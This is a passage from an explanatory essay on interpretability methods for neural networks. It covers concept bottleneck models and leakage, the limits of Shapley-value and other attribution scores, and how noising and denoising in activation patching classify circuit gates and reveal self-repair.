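Some researchers build the premises into the network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced a design with two parts. The first maps an input, such as an X-ray, to concepts that people understand, such as bone spurs, which act as the premises. The second predicts the conclusion, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that concept, which researchers call an intervention, and get a new prediction.

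An ensemble of such models could use either procedure. It could take a majority vote on each concept and apply one final predictor to the results, or it could take a majority vote on the models' final answers. If three models gave the same judgments as the three judges, the first procedure would produce "yes" and the second "no". No published study appears to compare the two procedures on the same models.

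A similar choice about when to draw the inference arises within a single model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) defines both soft and hard models. A *soft* model first summarises each concept as a probability, then passes these probabilities to the final predictor. A *hard* model first predicts an answer from each complete combination of present and absent concepts, then averages the answers, weighted by the probability of each combination.

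Suppose an image leaves three combinations of concepts equally likely, (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), and the answer is "yes" only if all three concepts are present. Each concept then has a two-thirds probability of being present. A model that rounded each probability separately would mark all three concepts as present and answer "yes", although all three possible combinations imply "no". A standard hard model would give "yes" a probability of 8/27, or about 30 per cent, because it treats the concepts as independent given the image.

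Park's model corrects this by representing typical combinations. It assigns the image to several hidden classes with different probabilities, predicts the concepts separately within each class, and averages the answers. With one class for each of the three combinations, it could give "yes" a probability close to zero. In tests on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose from 35.8 per cent with a single class, which makes the concepts independent, to 40.2 per cent with 200 classes. Concepts in real images depend on one another (a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat), so Nehring's argument for ignoring how judgments go together is weaker here than for a court.

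### Whether the concepts carry the decision

A concept bottleneck model's answer depends on the input only through the concepts, but this doesn't guarantee that an explanation listing those concepts is faithful. A concept's numerical value may contain more information than whether the concept is present, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, if a model gives "bone spurs" a probability of 0.7 for one disease and 0.9 for another, the final predictor can tell the diseases apart even though the explanation lists the same concept for both.

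*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve with access to the true concepts. Training both parts of the model together is a known cause of leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites work that found significant leakage from such training even when the concepts were uncorrelated.

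Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they carried no information about the pictures. A model that classifies images by the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1 per cent on CIFAR-100. Hard models and Park's own model scored exactly 1 per cent. A label-free model, which uses continuous scores from a separate image-and-text model instead of human annotations, still reached 65.3 per cent, almost the same as with the correct scores. The names of its concepts evidently had little to do with how it classified the images.

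High accuracy is no evidence that a model uses its concepts as its designers intended. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows mathematically that if a linear rule can separate the classes in the original image representation, a single layer with enough randomly chosen "concepts" preserves that separation with high probability.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is nevertheless desirable, because a list of concepts is seldom complete. The main experiment used photographs of birds with only 22 annotated concepts. One model had to rely on those concepts, while another could also use 500 unlabelled units. An extra training term rewarded the second model for answering correctly when the true concepts replaced its predicted ones. The second model identified 73.3 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent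 for the first, and detected the concepts about equally well. It also responded better to interventions.

The two models also relied on similar concepts. Of the five largest weights for each species, they had 4.3 in common on average, close to the 4.5 for two training runs of the strict model. Without the extra training term, the overlap fell to 2.0. This is good evidence that the concepts influence the second model's answers, but they explain those answers only in part, and Espinosa Zarlenga calls such explanations partial. The second model was right and the strict one wrong on at least a quarter of the images. For many of those, the reason was presumably the 500 unlabelled units, which an explanation that mentions only the 22 concepts omits.

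A leaky model is only partly premise-based. It derives its answer from its verdicts on the named premises and from other information, so those verdicts alone may not determine the answer.

### Why an explanation must follow the procedure

Compare the three-head network with a system that has the same three heads but treats each as a finished classifier. In the second system, a head votes "yes" only if it has written 1 for all three premises, and the majority of the votes decides. The systems receive identical outputs from their heads but respond differently to changes in them:

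| Change to the heads' outputs | Adds first, then infers | Infers first, then votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Head A also writes 1 for causation | Yes | No |
| Head A no longer writes 1 for duty | No | No |
| Heads A and B both write 1 for everything | Yes | Yes |

In both systems, each premise had the support of two heads, and every head's own verdict was "no". The support for the premises explains the first system's answer but would lead us to expect the wrong answer from the second. The heads' verdicts explain only the second system's answer. Each explanation fails only when we apply it to a system that combines the heads by the other procedure.

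If all three heads in the first system wrote (1,1,0), each head's own verdict would still be "no", but the sums would be 3, 3 and 0, and the network would answer "no" too. The same three verdicts can therefore occur with either answer, so no rule based only on the verdicts can explain this network.

The procedures also differ in which changes would alter the answer. In the system that adds first, replacing any one of the six 1s with a 0 turns "yes" into "no". In the system that votes on finished verdicts, changing any one of the nine numbers leaves the answer the same, because two heads would have to change their verdicts to reverse it. A faithful explanation has to describe the effects of such changes correctly, so an analyst needs to establish where the network combines its components before deciding whether to report their verdicts or their support for each premise.

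## What a single score per component leaves out

Many attribution methods give each component one number for its share in the result. They leave out the component's verdict and its support for each premise. Premise 1 of the sceptical argument assumes that such a number exists. The Shapley value is the candidate with the strongest theoretical backing. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members.

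### Averaging over every order of joining

Imagine switching on the components of a network one at a time. Each component gets credit for the change in the result when it joins, which is its marginal contribution. The size of the change depends on which components joined earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

*φ*ᵢ = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

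Here *S* is the set of components that joined before component *i*, and the payoff *v*(*S*) is the network's result with only those components active. With *n* components in total, *S* equals any given set of *s* other components in a fraction *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*! of the orders.

The payoff can be the gap between two logits, a yes-or-no answer coded as 1 or 0, or accuracy over many inputs. The Shapley value is the only scoring method that meets four conditions, or axioms, for every payoff:

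- *Sum-to-output*: the scores add up to the payoff with all components active minus the payoff with none.
- *Symmetry*: two components get the same score if they make the same change whenever either joins any set of the others.
- *Null player*: a component that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if a payoff is the sum of two others, such as the results on two test questions, each component's score is the sum of its two scores.

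Most applications in machine learning score the features of an input. SHAP, for example, estimates how much each feature contributes to the difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, instead scored the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. (A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image.) They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, and estimated the scores from a sample of orders because there are far too many possible sets to test. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters cut the classifier's accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing 20 cut it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference.

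Other researchers have used the method with different choices. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) treats a network's neurons as players in a game and removes a neuron by setting it to zero. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) describes Shapley Head Pruning, which removes attention heads specific to one language to reduce interference between languages.

### Different decisions with identical scores

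Let the payoff be 1 if a network outputs "yes" and 0 if it outputs "no". On the input 6, the toy network for divisibility by 6 outputs "yes" only when both of its components are active, so it combines them with AND. If the components are added one at a time, the second gets all the credit because adding it changes the payoff from 0 to 1. Each component is second in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2.

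If the constant against "yes" is 0.5 instead of 1.5, the network combines its components with OR and tests whether a number is divisible by 2 or by 3. On the input 6, either component is enough for "yes", so whichever joins first gets all the credit, and each again scores 1/2. But removing one component changes the answer only in the AND network.

The same thing happens with the three-head panel, whose answer is "yes" although every head's own verdict is "no". Removing any head gives "no", so the last head to join gets all the credit and each scores 1/3. In a majority vote that three components win 3–0, the second to join gets all the credit, and each again scores 1/3. Here every component's own verdict is "yes". A third network could require a unanimous vote, with the same scores:

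| Network | Active components needed for "yes" | Score of each | Own verdicts | Answer without one component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two components, AND | Both | 1/2 | All "yes" | No |
| Two components, OR | Either | 1/2 | All "yes" | Yes |
| Three-head panel | All three | 1/3 | All "no" | No |
| Majority vote, 3–0 | Any two | 1/3 | All "yes" | Yes |
| Unanimous vote, 3–0 | All three | 1/3 | All "yes" | No |

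These coincidences follow from two of the axioms. If *n* components are interchangeable, symmetry gives them equal scores. Sum-to-output makes those scores add up to 1 if the network answers "no" with no components active, so each gets 1/*n*, whatever rule the network uses to combine the components. Any other method that satisfies both axioms gives the same scores. So we cannot tell from the scores whether a decision overruled its components, which is what premise 2 asserts.

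The panel and the unanimous vote are even harder to tell apart, because they give the same answer for every set of active components. No calculation from those answers can distinguish them, including interaction scores, which measure what components achieve jointly and do separate AND from OR. They differ in what would happen if all three heads wrote what one of them writes, and removing heads never creates that situation.

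Using the gap between "yes" and "no" as the payoff helps in the simpler cases. Each component of the AND and OR networks then scores 1, and the gap with no components is −1.5 for AND and −0.5 for OR. Someone who knows these numbers and that the contributions add up can work out that removing one component leaves a gap of −0.5 in the AND network and 0.5 in the OR network.

This doesn't work for the panel. The first head to join leaves the gap at −2.5, the second raises it by 1 and the third by 2, so each head scores 1 on average across the orders of joining. A unanimous vote that starts at −2.5 and gains 1 from each component has the same scores, starting gap and final gap of 0.5, but its components' own verdicts are the opposite of the heads' verdicts.

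### Predicting the effect of a small change

Theorems about attribution show that the missing information can matter even for much simpler questions. The theorems concern input features, but an analyst can often apply them to components by treating the outputs of one layer's attention heads as inputs to the rest of the network. Heads in the same layer do not receive one another's outputs, so each can vary separately, as features can. However, Ghorbani and Zou reject this approach for calculating scores because it ignores how neurons interact with those in other layers.

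*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can tell from a feature's score how the output would respond to a small change in that feature. It considers methods that have the sum-to-output property and are linear in the sense that, if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get in a model with that feature alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one.

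The problem appears even in a model with one feature. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1, the sum-to-output property makes the feature's score equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, then keep rising. Another's might climb from 0 to 1.5 halfway along, fall to 1 at the actual input, then keep falling. The feature scores 1 in both models, but increasing it slightly from the actual input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

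Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. Their proof uses models that depend on a single feature. Linearity reduces the problem to that feature, and the sum-to-output property makes its score equal to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model's behaviour far from the input can move this average to any value without changing its behaviour near the input.

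The proof assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks normally satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, no test using only the scores can guarantee better performance than random guessing. For any such test, the worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves.

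We can learn little about typical networks from a worst-case guarantee, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained ones. On eight standard datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at inferring whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Local methods such as the gradient, which measures the model's sensitivity at the actual input, could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs to answer it.

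The corresponding question for a component is whether scaling up its output slightly would make the network favour its answer more strongly. The theorem carries over if the replacement value lies outside the small range in question, the later layers could be any function from a rich class, and the analyst knows only the scores. It does not apply to direct contributions when the final readout is linear. In that case, if a component adds 2 to the gap, increasing its output by a tenth adds another 0.2.

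### The number that does not fit

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) identifies a different conflict. It studies piecewise-linear networks, which divide the input space into regions. Within each region, the network's output is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant.

They consider two reasonable requirements. *Weak dependence* means that the scores stay the same throughout a region of inputs where the same formula applies. *Completeness*, in their sense, means that someone who has the scores and the input can recover the output, or its difference from the output for a baseline. This is more general than requiring the scores to sum to the output.

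Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. In one of their examples, the output is *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ when neither feature exceeds 1, and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ when both do. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 10 and 6 for the input (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 for (1.5, 1.5). The method therefore ranks the first feature higher at (4, 4) and the second higher at (1.5, 1.5), although both inputs lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to the first feature.

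A proof shows that no method can meet both requirements in general. With *D* features, the formula in a region has *D* weights and a constant, but there are only *D* scores. If the scores depend only on the formula and vary continuously with it, two different formulas must share the same scores, so nobody can recover both outputs from them. The conflict disappears if the network has no constants, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region so that the constant cancels out.

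The AND and OR networks are a small example of the same problem. On the gap, they give their components equal weights and differ only in the constant, which two component scores cannot also record. Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy, the full-gradient method, resembles counting the constant as a component. It scores the constants inside the network as well as the input features, and this longer list of scores satisfies both requirements. If a researcher merges the list into one picture with a single score for each pixel, the result is no longer guaranteed to satisfy both.

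Applying the theorem to components requires the part of the network after them to be piecewise linear. Many image classifiers meet this condition, but transformers normally contain smooth functions, so the proof as it stands does not cover them.

### A relevant feature with a score of zero

A feature can influence a decision and still have a Shapley value of zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gave examples, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proved that such cases exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features.

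They compare the scores with a definition from logic. A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. The payoff for a set of features is the average output when those features keep their values and the others vary, with every combination equally likely. All features and outputs are 0 or 1.

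In one example, the output copies feature *a* if the switch *s* is 0 and feature *b* if *s* is 1. When all three are 1, the output is 1. The smallest sufficient sets are {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *s*}, so all three features are relevant, but their Shapley values are 1/8 for *a*, 3/8 for *b* and 0 for *s*. The switch gets 0 because its effects cancel out. Fixing it after *a* alone lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2, fixing it after *b* alone raises the average from 3/4 to 1, and fixing it first or last changes nothing.

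An irrelevant feature can even get the largest score. In another example, the output is 1 only if a fourth feature is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. When all four are 1, the output is 0. The values of the first three features guarantee this output, so the fourth is irrelevant. Yet it scores 0.17, while the others score −0.12 each. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for every number of features from four upwards, there are functions whose top-scoring feature is irrelevant. They do this by adding such a feature to a smaller function.

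Their proofs don't show that misranking is common. Their lower bound guarantees only that at least 14 of the more than four billion functions of five features have a relevant feature with a score of zero. They describe the bounds as fairly loose, so the true number may be much higher.

The problem also arises with real-valued features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a function of two such features in which fixing the first guarantees the output. The first feature scores 0, and the second, which is irrelevant, scores 1/2. A continuous function can produce the same scores.

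In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), this group of researchers traces the problem to the payoff rather than to Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) holds that the payoff is the only cause. The group's replacement payoff is modelled on voting games that Shapley studied with Martin Shubik. It is 1 if a set of features is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the switch example, *b* then scores 2/3, while *a* and *s* score 1/6 each. In the example with four features, the irrelevant one scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each.

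Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from the two payoffs on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The average ranged from zero on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, which is too strong for the iris result but fair for the larger datasets, where the overlap was mostly low.

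The examples also apply to components that a researcher switches on and off, even without averaging over combinations. Suppose *a*, *b* and *s* are components that each output 1 when active and 0 when removed. The Shapley values are now 1/2 for *a*, 1/2 for *b* and 0 for the switch *s*. *a* and *b* get equal credit even though, with all three active, the network copies *b* whatever the value of *a*.

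The replacement payoff corrects this ranking by giving *b* four times the score of *a*, but it does not show how the network combines its components. When two components are on, each scores 1/2 whether the network joins them by AND, so that only the pair is sufficient for "yes", or by OR, so that either is sufficient alone.

### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Even if one model's scores are accurate, a second model trained on the same data may rank the features differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another. They show that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

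- *Faithful*: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- *Stable*: it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- *Complete*: it puts one of every two features above the other, with no ties.

"Faithful" here means only that the ranking agrees with the scores, and "complete" means that it orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up to the output. The proof assumes that for any two collinear features, training can produce one model in which the first scores higher and another in which the second does. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it contradicts the scores of one of them.

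The assumption is plausible because a model can predict about equally well from either of two features that carry nearly the same information. If a loan model can predict default from an applicant's income or from a closely related measure of debt, chance in training may decide which it relies on. Caraker and colleagues simulated loan applications with five correlated kinds of income. For 43 per cent of rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

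They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one correlated pair of features, more than 10 per cent of the models disagreed with the others about which feature mattered more. By this test, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. The rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest. Part of this difference may arise because datasets with more features contain more pairs, and a single unstable pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable.

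Correlation between features alone does not make a ranking unstable. In data from the lending company Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but one feature in each pair was clearly more important and their order never became unreliable.

One remedy, DASH, trains many models separately and averages the sizes of each feature's SHAP scores. Equally useful features then come out roughly tied, so the method gives up completeness to gain stability. On a German credit dataset, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of disagreement for one pair of features from 40 per cent to zero, but a rate of 16 per cent remained for two almost identical features in Taiwanese credit card data.

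The average describes what models of this kind tend to rely on. It doesn't explain one decision by one network, since that network may have relied entirely on a feature that the average ranks as tied. Caraker and colleagues draw the same distinction between explaining a model and explaining a population of models. An explanation of only one fixed network doesn't have to be stable across retraining, and their theorem doesn't rule it out.

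Applying the theorem to components requires a way to identify the same component in different networks. Income is the same feature in every loan model, but the third head in a layer of one network need not correspond to the third head in another. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, exchanges their scores without changing the function the network computes. If the two scores differ, a ranking by position therefore cannot be both faithful and stable. An analyst could instead match heads by what they do, but would then have to show that the matched heads rank in opposite orders in equally good networks.

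Caraker and colleagues trained the transformer language model DistilBERT five times to recognise positive and negative reviews, and ranked the words in test sentences by how much attention they received. The order of neighbouring words was unstable for 14.5 per cent of pairs. They present this as preliminary evidence, because attention weights are not Shapley values and the theorem does not cover them.

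### The likeness to Arrow's theorem

A conflict among three requirements that each seem reasonable resembles the impossibility theorems for voting. The most famous is economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow showed that a dictatorship is the only such rule that works for every set of voters' rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options based only on how voters rank those two.

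Caraker and colleagues tried to derive both theorems from a common framework and concluded that the likeness is "a useful heuristic but not a formal unification". Arrow's theorem holds even though the rule may take all the voters' rankings into account. A stable ranking of features, by contrast, must stay the same whichever model it describes, so it can't agree with two models that contradict each other. They acknowledge that this is a one-line observation.

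Their comparison also treats whole models as voters and features as candidates, whereas applying judgment aggregation to a single network treats its components as voters. The theorem on rankings is therefore no evidence that a network's components face Arrow's problem, and it does not imply the theorems on question-by-question voting.

### The case for fair division

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it correctly solves a narrower problem. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the central question of cooperative game theory as how to share a total payoff fairly and consistently among the players. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) similarly interprets the Shapley formula as one in which each player, on joining, demands the value it adds as fair compensation.

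By this standard, the identical scores are correct. Two components deserve equal credit when both are necessary for the result, and also when each is sufficient. No head in the panel contributed more than another, so each deserves a third of the credit, even though the network's decision went against all three. Caraker and colleagues likewise stress that SHAP correctly calculates each model's Shapley values, and Létoffé and colleagues keep the formula but change the payoff.

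The defence works for questions about shares, but fails if a user treats the shares as an account of how the network reached its answer, which some researchers encourage. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) restates the question of how to allocate the payoff equitably as the question of how to interpret a prediction faithfully. The AND and OR networks show that these are different questions. The fair shares are the same in both networks, but a faithful explanation must state that removing one component would change the answer in the AND network and not in the OR network. Huang and Marques-Silva similarly object that the axioms come with no proof that Shapley values capture any property an explanation should have.

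Premise 1 is therefore true only with the qualification that a component's Shapley value, though definite once the analyst chooses a payoff and a way of removing components, depends on those choices. In the toy network on the input 6, each component's score is 1/2 if the payoff is the answer and 1 if the payoff is the gap. An analyst can report either score accurately, as long as they also state the choices behind it and do not present it as the component's verdict.

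## Removing and restoring components

A researcher can test whether a decision depended on a component by changing the component's output and running the network again. The two standard versions of this experiment can give opposite results on the same network.

### Noising and denoising

Both versions of activation patching need a normal input and an altered one that leads to a different answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". In *noising*, the researcher runs the network on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's output with its output on the Louvre prompt. If the network no longer answers "Rome", the component's normal output was necessary for that answer. In *denoising*, the researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt but restores the component's output from the Colosseum prompt. If the network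 then answers "Rome", that output was sufficient to restore the answer. Neither version detects components whose output is the same on both prompts, such as one that indicates only that the sentence is in English.

A component that passes the denoising test may be only the last of several that the answer depends on. Suppose a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the two words together. If the altered prompt consists of two random words, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, because the restored value already reflects both words. Restoring only the head does not bring it back, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising shows that the answer needs both the head and the neuron.

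### How each test reads a vote

Suppose a network normally answers "yes", and in the altered run every component outputs zero, so the network answers "no". Testing one component at a time then gives these results:

| Network | Answer after noising one component | Answer after denoising one component |
|---|---|---|
| Two components, AND | No | No |
| Two components, OR | Yes | Yes |
| Majority vote, 3–0 | Yes | No |
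| Three-head panel | No | No |

In the 3–0 majority, changing one vote still leaves two for "yes". If all three votes are first changed to "no", restoring one still leaves two for "no". No component is pivotal, so testing components one at a time finds none responsible, although all three agree with the decision. In the three-head panel, every head is pivotal, although each head's own verdict is "no". These tests therefore don't measure whether a component agrees with the decision.

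Noising two components at once would reveal that the majority depends on them. But the number of possible combinations doubles with every extra component, so nobody can test them all in a large network. (Philosophers have proposed graded responsibility for such overdetermined outcomes.)

The result also depends on what the researcher measures. In the toy network for divisibility by 6, the answer on the input 6 needs both components, but each adds 1 to the logit gap whether or not the other is active. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that all-or-nothing measures can make one contributor look decisive just because it takes the total past a threshold. It recommends the logit gap for exploratory work.

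### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the difference between noising and denoising to classify the connections in a circuit. They distinguish three ways in which several sending components can affect a receiving one:

- In an *AND gate*, the receiver affects the output only if all the senders are active.
- In an *OR gate*, the receiver has its full effect if at least one sender is active.
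- In an *ADDER gate*, the senders' effects add up, so removing any sender weakens the receiver.

As a corollary, noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, because the remaining sender keeps an OR gate active. Denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates, because restoring one sender is not enough to activate an AND gate.

It also follows that the smallest circuit that can reproduce the behaviour has every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the completeness test, which requires that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, has every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate. A circuit can therefore reproduce the behaviour perfectly while omitting a component that would take over if an included one failed. An explanation based on that circuit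 would wrongly predict that removing the included component changes the answer.

Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had already demonstrated this in a toy transformer with two heads feeding an OR gate, where none of the three methods it tested found both heads. Chen and colleagues explain how the failure varies with the method:

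- ACDC removes edges one after another and keeps those whose removal matters. It finds one edge of an OR gate, and the order of the search determines which.
- EdgePruning trains a mask that switches edges off. It also finds one edge, which depends on the mask's starting values.
- EAP estimates each edge's effect from gradients while all the other edges remain in place. It finds neither edge.

To fix this, they run both noising and denoising. They classify edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER.

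They tested this on GPT-2 Small with three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second task, it must give a later end date for a war that began in 1517. In the third, it must complete "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges.

Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. On IOI, removing 1,000 edges left the network with an accuracy of 33 per cent instead of 40 for ACDC, 26 instead of 39 for EAP, and 26 instead of 32 for EdgePruning. The combined circuits also varied less across searches with 30 random seeds. At the same size and on the same task, two noising circuits differed on average by about 90 more edges than two combined ones for EdgePruning, 22 more for ACDC,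 and 5 more for EAP.

The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found by noising alone, and both did better than those found by denoising alone. Chen and colleagues concede that, without a significant gain in faithfulness, their contribution is mainly theoretical. But their corollary implies that the gain should be small, since one edge of each OR gate is enough to reproduce the behaviour.

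Scores for circuit completeness are not always comparable between studies. Chen and colleagues measure how far the output moves when they remove the circuit, so a higher score is better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead measures how much of normal performance remains after the circuit is removed, so the ideal score is zero.

The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates depend heavily on the search method. In the 5,000-edge circuits for IOI, each type made up 30 to 41 per cent of the edges with ACDC, whereas ADDER edges made up 57 per cent with EdgePruning. Chen and colleagues attribute this to EdgePruning's focus on individual edges, which disadvantages AND and OR gates because their edges share a single effect.

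They also keep the noising and denoising circuits at similar sizes. If the sizes were exactly equal, the numbers of AND and OR edges would be equal too, because each number is the size of one circuit minus the number of edges the two circuits share. The proportions are therefore weak evidence of how often a network uses each gate.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, AND gates mostly combined attention heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function. This suggests that the heads joined by an OR gate can replace one another.

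### Connections that fit none of the gates

These three gates cannot represent every circuit, although Chen and colleagues claim that they can. In all three, and in any combination of them, activating another sender never weakens the receiver. Exclusive-or (XOR) is on when exactly one of its two senders is on, so activating the second sender when the first is already on turns it off.

When both senders of an XOR gate are active, the receiver is off, and noising either sender turns it on. When both are inactive, denoising either sender also turns it on. Both experiments find both edges, so the sorting rule labels them ADDER. Noising both senders would distinguish the two gates, because it leaves an XOR gate's receiver as it was but does more damage in an ADDER gate than noising one sender does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that XOR gates may exist and that their method cannot identify the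 logic of one, but reply that the three types cover every edge they find. This is true by construction, because every edge they find must appear in the noising circuit, the denoising circuit or both.

A majority vote causes a similar error. Suppose a hidden unit fires if at least two of heads A, B and C write 1, and all three do. An ACDC-style search that tests the heads in that order drops A and keeps B and C, whether it uses noising or denoising. The rule then labels B and C as ADDER and leaves out A, although all three heads have the same role. A majority can be written with AND and OR gates, but the network contains no separate nodes for those gates. Components that push against the answer do not fit the scheme either, because activating one weakens the result.

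### Self-repair

Single removals are also misleading when later components compensate for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the first known example came from the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, where three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. When researchers removed them, later heads made up for part of the loss. Two heads that normally push against the correct name accounted for 39 per cent of this compensation.

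McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer can cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of removing individual attention heads in the language model Pythia-1B over a million tokens, and found that the network partly compensated for the loss of many of the later heads.

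Compensation can be large enough to hide the most important components. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three name movers changes the gap between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

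A completely dormant backup can be provably indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if the researcher has only its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact network. One method therefore removes the main heads first, then measures how much more each remaining head matters once they are gone. It ranked a known backup above another head in 94 per cent of possible pairs, compared with 67 per cent for the best score based on the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. The method's main limitation is that the researcher must already know which components to remove first.

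### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair usually happens without any component switching on. Suppose a core neuron adds 4 to the gap, a later neuron always subtracts half of what the core adds, and the other components add 1. The gap is then 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Removing the core neuron leaves a gap of 1, so the gap falls by 2 instead of 4. The fall is smaller because the later neuron no longer subtracts 2, which makes it look as if that neuron repaired half the damage.

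A single removal cannot distinguish this *counterweight* from a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the core's signal in steps, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail, which makes one true and the other false. They call the strength of the signal the dose, λ. It is 1 at the core's normal value, −1 at its value for the other statement, and 0 halfway between. A backup that switches on should contribute nothing extra until the dose falls below some level. A counterweight's contribution should instead follow a straight line:

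*E*(λ) = *own* + *γ*λ

Here *own* is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core. The value of *γ* is negative for a counterweight and positive for a *relay*, which passes on the core's signal.

In four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two core neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the gap between "true" and "false". Of 81 later units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, although another smooth curve might have done so too.

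This is good evidence that the intact model already contains opposition to the core, at least for this task and for units chosen this way. On IOI, seven of the ten heads the experiment could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Some of the other three may still be backups that switch on.

Counterweights pose a problem for premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that every component is against the decision. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B switched from lowering the gap in favour of the correct answer by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. Whether such a neuron opposes an answer depends on what another component does, so a verdict measured in the normal run may not hold after an intervention.

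### How the replacement value changes the result

Whether a component appears to matter can depend on the value that replaces its output. In the three-head panel, head A is pivotal if zeros replace its output, but not if the replacement comes from an input on which head A writes 1 for all three premises.

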